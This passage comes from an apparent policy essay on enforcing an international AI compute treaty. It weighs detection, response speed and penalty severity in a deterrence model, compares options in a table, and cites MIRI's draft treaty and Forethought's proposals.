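Penalties also need to fit the violation. MIRI's draft forbids unregistered clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and nobody would believe a threat to bomb a country over a cluster of 20. Even if states did believe it, one that was already hiding 20 chips would have little reason not to hide 200,000, which is Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence. MIRI's draft gives the Council a range of responses, so it can treat these cases differently. Destroying all data centres is suitable only for a violation that is both very large and nearly certain.

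The draft's weak point is that an inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council. If that consensus must include the accused state, the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, but a government that struck on the basis of secret intelligence would have trouble convincing others that it was right.

### False alarms

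Gan's model has no false alarms, so it makes heavy penalties look safer than they are. If one in ten compliant states is wrongly punished, complying in Gan's example is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the chance of punishing a real violator has to rise from 32 to 39 per cent to deter violations. If the penalty is the loss of everything, the required chance rises from 18 to 26 per cent.

The effect on the accuser may be larger. Like a juror in a case with a heavy sentence, a government should want stronger evidence before it bombs a data centre than before it asks for an inspection. If the heaviest penalty halved the chance of a response, it would deter less than Gan's milder penalty with a certain response, because the parties would have to detect 35 per cent of violations instead of 32 per cent.

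Forethought suggests that as compute grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres whenever they detect a violation, without human approval. This would address hesitation and delay, but no person would have a chance to notice a mistake before the bombs fell, and the other side's system might treat the attack as a violation.

A response that governments can reverse is much safer. Withholding the messages that chips need to keep running would quickly stop a suspected training run. If the suspicion proved wrong, the chips could start again, and the accused country would have lost some computing time. Forethought warns that a violator might secretly have disabled the mechanism, so inspectors would need to test it regularly.

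Friedman objects more broadly that making countries vulnerable to each other does not necessarily make them stable. He also criticises the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states with their own interests. Either host could object to an attack on its soil or demand a say in when one happens, which would make the threat slower to carry out and less certain.

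### What evidence about criminals adds

Numerical estimates from studies of burglars and drunk drivers do not carry over to nuclear-armed states. The effect of a police guard on car theft in Buenos Aires cannot be used to predict how China would respond to ten more inspections, and the calculations above use no elasticities from criminology.

The case for certainty in a compute treaty rests on two points unrelated to criminal psychology: a violator caught early enough loses what it hoped to gain, and a penalty has no effect unless someone imposes it. Danish taxpayers and Gujarati factories, who had time to plan, behaved as though both points mattered. The history of treaties adds a few cases involving states or international shipping. Oil tankers, for example, complied once ports could see violations and detain ships. In none of these cases could the violator gain enough to put itself beyond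 punishment.

The objection also weakens one common argument against severity. Most of the reasons longer prison sentences deter poorly do not apply to governments, and Miller's research on nuclear weapons suggests that sanctions may deter governments better than longer sentences deter burglars. The reasons to doubt severe penalties in a compute treaty are that a winner might escape them and that its rivals might not impose them.

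Gan also simplifies by assuming that governments are risk-neutral. A cautious government might comply even if the chance of detection were below 32 per cent, while one that expected to fall permanently behind might risk cheating even if the chance were much higher.

### What to pay for first

The table below compares several ways of improving a weak treaty, using the same payoffs as before. Before any improvement, the parties find and prove 40 per cent of violations in time and respond to half of those. The treaty deters a violation if the chance of a penalty is at least the figure in the column for its prize.

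| Change | Chance of a timely penalty | Needed if T = 3.2 | Needed if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 32% | 83% |
| Detection rises to 80% | 40% | 32% | 83% |
| Response rises to 90% | 36% | 32% | 83% |
| Violator loses everything | 20% | 18% | 69% |
| Violator loses everything, but response falls to 40% | 16% | 18% | 69% |
| Detection rises to 95% and response to 90% | 86% | 32% | 83% |

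For the smaller prize, any one of the three improvements works, although the heavy penalty stops working if it makes a response slightly less likely. For the larger prize, no single improvement is enough, and the parties need both very good detection and a nearly automatic response.

This suggests settling the response first, because doing so costs little compared with a global monitoring system, and the chance of a penalty can never exceed the chance of a response. Before signing, the parties would agree who decides whether a violation has occurred, how long they have to decide, and what happens if they cannot agree. The accused state should have no veto. A temporary, reversible response, such as switching off the suspected chips, could begin automatically while inspectors investigate. Speed also matters. In Gan's example, a response that takes one month shortens the life of the agreement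 from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month response shortens it to 10.9.

The next priority would be to keep the response window long. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's agreement would last only 10.9 months, so slower growth in chips should make it last longer. Forethought leans towards an alternative to Plan A in which governments stop the growth of computing hardware and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would avoid building up the chips that make a later breakout fast. But software leaks to covert programmes more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable language may be safer than small, efficient ones that do not. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the extra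 time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of today's AI.

The treaty can also give governments more to lose by leaving it. In Gan's model, if both countries do equally good safety research during the pause and can verify it, complying becomes safer and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. The treaty could also give them less to lose, which is a serious risk. If the follower believed that the pause would keep it in second place permanently, and valued complying at only 1.5, the required chance of a timely penalty would rise from 32 to 77 per cent.

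Most of the remaining money should go to detection, starting with whichever violation has the highest expected profit. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families to encourage people to report hidden sites. A MIRI researcher guesses, with little confidence, that progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate without the 500 most important researchers. If so, inspectors could learn a lot by keeping track of a few hundred people, at least until AI systems can do the research themselves. Spending should continue well beyond the calculated break-even point, because nobody knows how much a rival's leaders value the prize.

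Heavier penalties come after these measures. The most useful are those that the other parties would want to impose anyway, such as ending chip sales to the violator, and specific penalties for refusing an inspection. Preparations to destroy data centres belong last, because they are of little use without early proof and a mistake could start a war.

Several conditions would change this order. If a treaty already had an automatic response that everyone believed in, detection should come first. If inspections exposed military secrets, each additional inspection might do more harm than a stronger sanction, and the parties would have to accept less detection. Penalties should come earlier for a small state that depends on the treaty's leading members for trade or protection, because those members could impose sanctions with little harm to themselves. Penalties should also come earlier if the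 advantage from cheating is modest or temporary, since a violator caught after three years would still be punished.

The order would also fail if dangerous AI no longer needed many chips. In an online discussion of Plan A that the AI Futures Project started, one participant asked what would keep a deal stable if researchers discovered an extremely efficient algorithm and both governments had it. Each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing. More chip inspectors would not help, and heavier penalties would rarely apply because hardly anyone would be caught. The parties would have to restrict algorithm research before that discovery, as MIRI proposes, or rely on each government being too afraid of the technology to use it.
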